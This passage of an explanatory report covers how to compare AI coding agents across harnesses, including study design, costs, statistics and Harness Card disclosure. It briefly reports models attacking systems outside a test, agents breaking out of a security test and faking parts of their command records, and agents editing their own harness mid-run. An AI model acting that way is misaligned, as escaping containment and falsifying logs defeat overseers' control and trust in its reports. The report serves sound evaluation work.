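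The shared and native designs cost the same, so the choice between them depends on the question. The native design is more informative for a company that will buy Claude Code or Codex as it stands, and for anyone studying how a deployed agent behaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites preliminary results from OpenAI on how often its models attack systems outside the test. The rate in a production harness with its usual system prompt can be less than a hundredth of the rate in OpenAI's research set-up. The figure applies to one evaluation, but it suggests that a research harness can be a poor guide to a product's safety.

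The grid costs three times as much but is the most flexible. If it includes each developer's native harness, the evaluator can make the shared, native and averaged comparisons from the same data, and can reweight the harnesses later without new runs.

Tuning a harness for each model comes closest to what a skilled user or attacker would do. Trying 20 versions per model on 50 tuning tasks would add 3,000 runs to the 1,800.

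### Does a shared harness favour some models?

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best agents can do. This is sensible advice, but any shared harness may favour models trained with something similar. Zhu and colleagues object to testing every model in a commercial product for this reason, arguing that running a rival's model in Claude Code mainly shows how well it works with software built for someone else's model. A plain harness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model trained to use special editing tools must work without them.

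One option is to test the models in several shared harnesses. If one model leads in all of them, its lead is unlikely to come from a lucky fit with one harness. The harnesses should differ in how they present tools and manage context, since using three close variants of mini-SWE-agent would add little to using one.

Another reply is to run each model in its native harness as well, as Shi and colleagues did with the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index.

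| | Native harness | Terminus-2 (shared) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 11.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which is some evidence that Terminus-2 didn't decide the ranking. But the native scores don't show why each model did better in its native harness. Terminus-2 has no built-in image or web tools, so part of the gain may come from tools that any model could have used. Evaluators also need native runs for each kind of task, because *Finding the Right Fit* reports that native pairings do well on some tasks and less well on others.

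### A small study, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of three similar models is best at fixing bugs, and decides on a grid with three harnesses.

The evaluator starts by writing down the estimand. It might be the difference between two models in the share of bugs they fix on one attempt, averaged equally over the three harnesses. The evaluator should also state the smallest difference that would matter, because this determines how many tasks a paired test needs.

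Yao and colleagues gave every agent the same files and a limit of 150 turns. They also had each harness start shortening the history at 200,000 tokens, using its own method. The same limit can be much stricter for one pairing of model and harness than for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness made more than 40 requests to the model on 85 of 274 tasks, while the other six harnesses never did. A limit of 40 requests would therefore have affected only Nanobot, and 51 of those 85 runs went on to score at least 0.8 out of 1. Limits that few runs reach are safest, unless real users face a particular limit on time or money.

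All the harnesses should give the model the same access. If one lets the model search the web, the others should too, although the format of the search tool can differ because it is part of the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* compares 66 configurations without fully matching tools or budgets, so differences in its results can't be attributed to a particular component.

Equal tuning effort is harder to define. If the evaluator spends the same amount of money on each model, a cheaper model gets far more tuning runs. In Goose, a run cost Yao and colleagues about 27 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, so $100 would buy about 360 runs for Sol and 7,100 for Luna. Giving each model the same number of tuning runs is usually fairer, because engineers then have as many chances to notice and fix problems with one model as with another.

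If a harness's developers have spent a year fixing problems with one model, that model has an advantage even when every model now gets equal effort. A similar imbalance arises when researchers compare their own harness with existing ones. *HarnessBridge* (2026) tests a trainable controller against Terminus-2, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands at their official settings, without tuning them for the benchmark. This is a fair comparison with those harnesses as supplied, but it doesn't show how well they would have done with the same effort.

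All tuning should use tasks that are not in the final test, preferably from different code projects.

The evaluator then freezes the versions and runs every pairing three times, in random order over the same days, so that a provider's outage or model change is about equally likely to affect each pairing.

Scores from three runs of 200 tasks are still fairly noisy. If two identical runs disagree on 20% of tasks, the gap between two models in one harness has a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. The change in that gap from one harness to another combines four scores, so its margin is about ±5.1 points. These margins apply only to these 200 tasks and would be wider for a claim about bug fixing in general. A study of this size can detect a large interaction, but it can't rank three models that are within a couple of points of each other.

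### Crashes, logs and results

Before comparing scores, the evaluator has to separate runs that crashed from runs that finished with a wrong answer. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues call a run valid if it ends normally and leaves something the scorer can read, even if the answer is wrong. This distinction can change which harness scores higher. With MiniMax M3 on 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepAgents scores 31.1% and Codex 30.6% when only valid runs count. If invalid runs count as failures, DeepAgents falls to 25.6% and Codex stays at 30.6%.

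A high rate of valid runs isn't enough either. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 scored far higher in DeepAgents, where 53% of its runs were valid, than in Codex, where all were valid.

The scoring rule for runs that reach the time limit can also affect the results. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for small local models, scores these runs as zero, then scores them again by grading the files the agent left behind. In one comparison, grading the files raised OpenCode's mean score from 0 to 0.188 and Goose's from 0.262 to 0.327. The plan should name one rule as the main one, and the report should give the result under both.

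The evaluator can rerun tasks that failed because the provider was down. Requests blocked by a provider's safety filter need a separate count because, as Zhu and colleagues note, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a request was blocked or the model was incompetent.

Evaluators then have to read logs from every pairing, including those from successful runs. Yao and colleagues found errors in 403 of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, so an error in a failed run may not be what caused the failure. Evaluators should store the logs where the agent can't change them. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, the agents had faked small parts of the record so that it showed commands other than the ones they ran.

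Each score and each gap between models needs an interval. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues calculate these intervals with a bootstrap over tasks. Each time they draw a task, they include all its repetitions in every pairing, which preserves the advantage of testing every agent on the same tasks.

The report should give the interaction for each pairing and each kind of task, because an average can hide it. In the same study, the rate of valid runs for Kimi in Codex was 17.6 points below the additive formula's prediction on SWE-bench and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, but the difference averaged 0.1 points over six benchmarks. The report should also include reversals if both leads exceed the noise. Vats and Golev also recommend reporting token use, waiting time and the full specification of each harness.

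### What the study would cost

Testing three models in each of three harnesses on 200 tasks, with three runs per task, takes 5,400 runs. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues report spending $215.79 on the 1,800 runs of their own grid, or about 12 cents each. At that rate, 5,400 runs would cost about $650. They would take about 250 hours one after another, and much less in parallel.

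Other tasks and models can cost far more. Yao and colleagues paid an average of 25 cents per run for the models they reached through commercial interfaces, which would bring the total to about $1,340. On Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues paid an average of $2.15 per task for the three leading models over both harnesses. At that rate, 5,400 runs would cost about $11,600.

These totals leave out tuning and the engineers' time. Trying five versions of each of the nine pairings on 20 tasks would add 900 runs. Trying 20 versions on 50 tasks would add 9,000 runs, which is more than the study itself requires.

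An evaluator limited to 3,600 runs could drop one harness or one of the three repetitions. Dropping a repetition is usually the better choice, because extra harnesses tend to raise the generalizability coefficient more than extra runs do. Two runs per pairing are still enough to separate the interaction from noise.

### The Harness Card and the two-by-two grid

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) calls for every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven layers.

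| Layer | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits |
| Tool | List of tools, their format, error messages |
| Context | Maximum length, summarising, retrieval, memory |
| Scheduling | Control loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule |
| Observability | Logs, traces, saved checkpoints |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests |
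| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, human approval |

The card for the full harness in their own experiment lists a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens, three attempts at failed calls and a self-check. Their more detailed table shows that the minimal harness allowed 200,000 tokens of context and differed from the full one in many other ways. The experiment therefore compares whole harnesses and can't show which change helped.

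The seven layers have no field for the model's provider, interface or reasoning setting, although all three can change a score. Gertler and colleagues propose an eight-component specification that fills part of this gap. It also requires the name, version and role of every model, which would show whether Claude Code had passed some of the work to a smaller model.

To measure the harness's effect, which disclosure alone doesn't do, Zhang and colleagues propose a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, environment, scoring, model settings and stopping rules held constant. The harnesses must differ in something that should affect reliability, such as how they compress the context or recover from errors. With 200 tasks and three runs per task for each model-harness pair, a two-by-two grid takes 2,400 runs and costs about $290 at 12 cents per run.

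They recommend reporting harness variance, model variance, the ratio between them and the number of reversals. They add partial eta-squared, which compares the interaction with the noise:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations, and the error term requires repeated runs.

This number can be high even when the interaction is small. For the scores in Zhang and colleagues' grid, it works out at about 0.92, although the interaction has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, because the repeated runs were almost identical. If those runs had disagreed on 7% of tasks, which is closer to what Liu and Han measured on SWE-bench Verified, the same averages would give about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic is biased upwards in small grids and that a high value doesn't imply reversals.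 Most readers would find the interaction in percentage points, with an interval, more useful.

### A unified framework

In a proposal first published in February 2026, Zhu and colleagues go further and call for using the same harness in all comparisons between models. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which holds the airflow constant so that engineers can test two wings against each other. Benchmark authors would supply the instructions, tools and environment, and an automatic test of success for each task. A common framework would determine how the harness builds prompts, stores history and interprets tool calls. It would also define measures of success, cost and speed, and a list of failure types.

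The framework would change through numbered releases, with public discussion of each revision. Nobody would directly compare scores from different releases, a rule that MLPerf, a set of tests for computing hardware, already follows. Developers could keep improving their products as they liked, because the framework would apply only to comparisons between models.

A standard harness would remove many accidental differences, such as one tester's strict parser and another's lenient one. But it would still measure the gap between models in only one harness, and the gap may be different in another. Zhu and colleagues suggest an open-source harness called smolagents as the standard, and cite its use in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) as evidence that the plan is practical. But HAL uses smolagents for its generalist harness, in which o3 solved none of the coding tasks. A faulty combination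 of model and harness like that would distort more results in a universal standard than on one leaderboard.

They also expect scores from custom harnesses to remain directly comparable if the harnesses use the same interface, tool handling and memory format. This seems too optimistic, because harnesses that share all three can still differ in their prompts or retry rules, so their scores may not satisfy measurement invariance.

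A testing system can also standardise conditions without using a single harness. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* describes AlphaDiana, which gives agents the same budgets, scoring and logging while letting the evaluator vary both the model and the harness. This seems the better way to compare models if the evaluator can afford it, because the evaluator can see when a result depends on the harness.

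### What disclosure can't fix

A company may not want to publish its harness, since that could reveal design choices that competitors would copy. Gertler and colleagues suggest that companies keep their source code and private prompts secret but let authorised auditors check them. That could satisfy a regulator or a large customer, but other researchers still could not reproduce the score.

Some parts of a harness may run on the provider's side of the interface, where an outside tester can't see them. A provider could add instructions to a request, run a search or shorten the history before the text reaches the model. The tester would then attribute the effect to the model, even in a well-controlled grid. Content filters are a known example. Zhu and colleagues note that a prompt that works through OpenAI's own interface can fail through Microsoft's Azure service. A tester can list such components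 as unknown and record the date and provider, but only the provider can disclose what they do.

Harnesses also change quickly. Gertler and colleagues date version 2.0 of Claude Code to 29 September 2025, and Yao and colleagues tested version 2.1.220 in 2026. If Anthropic released every version from 2.1.0 to 2.1.220, it averaged more than three releases a week. An evaluator can freeze one version for a study, but customers will be using another by the time the results come out. Rerunning a small fixed set of tasks on each new version would at least show when the old scores are no longer a good guide.

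An agent may change its own harness during a run, for example by editing its instructions or tools. Gertler and colleagues therefore want a record of the configuration at the start and end of each run, and of every important change in between. They say Claude Code doesn't produce such records automatically, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

Selective choice of harness is the hardest problem, because the published Harness Card can still be completely accurate. On ShellBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Codex and lost to it in Claude Code. Either company could publish only the comparison its model won. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open question in their proposal for the card.

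*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes that each score come with a list of the records that the analysis read, filtered out or merged. This would expose runs that evaluators dropped from the analysis, but not a harness that they tried and never mentioned. A public plan written before the runs would help more, as would a leaderboard that records every attempt made on its own machines.

It is unclear whether any AI lab or public leaderboard has adopted one of these formats. Gertler and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no law that specifically requires a common harness record. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't set a standard format for describing the harness. Some researchers already disclose parts of what a card would contain. Yao and colleagues list the exact version of each harness, and Shi and colleagues have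 published the full records of their large evaluation. Gertler and colleagues think wider adoption will most likely come from leaderboards that refuse entries without a harness description and from large customers that refuse to buy without one.
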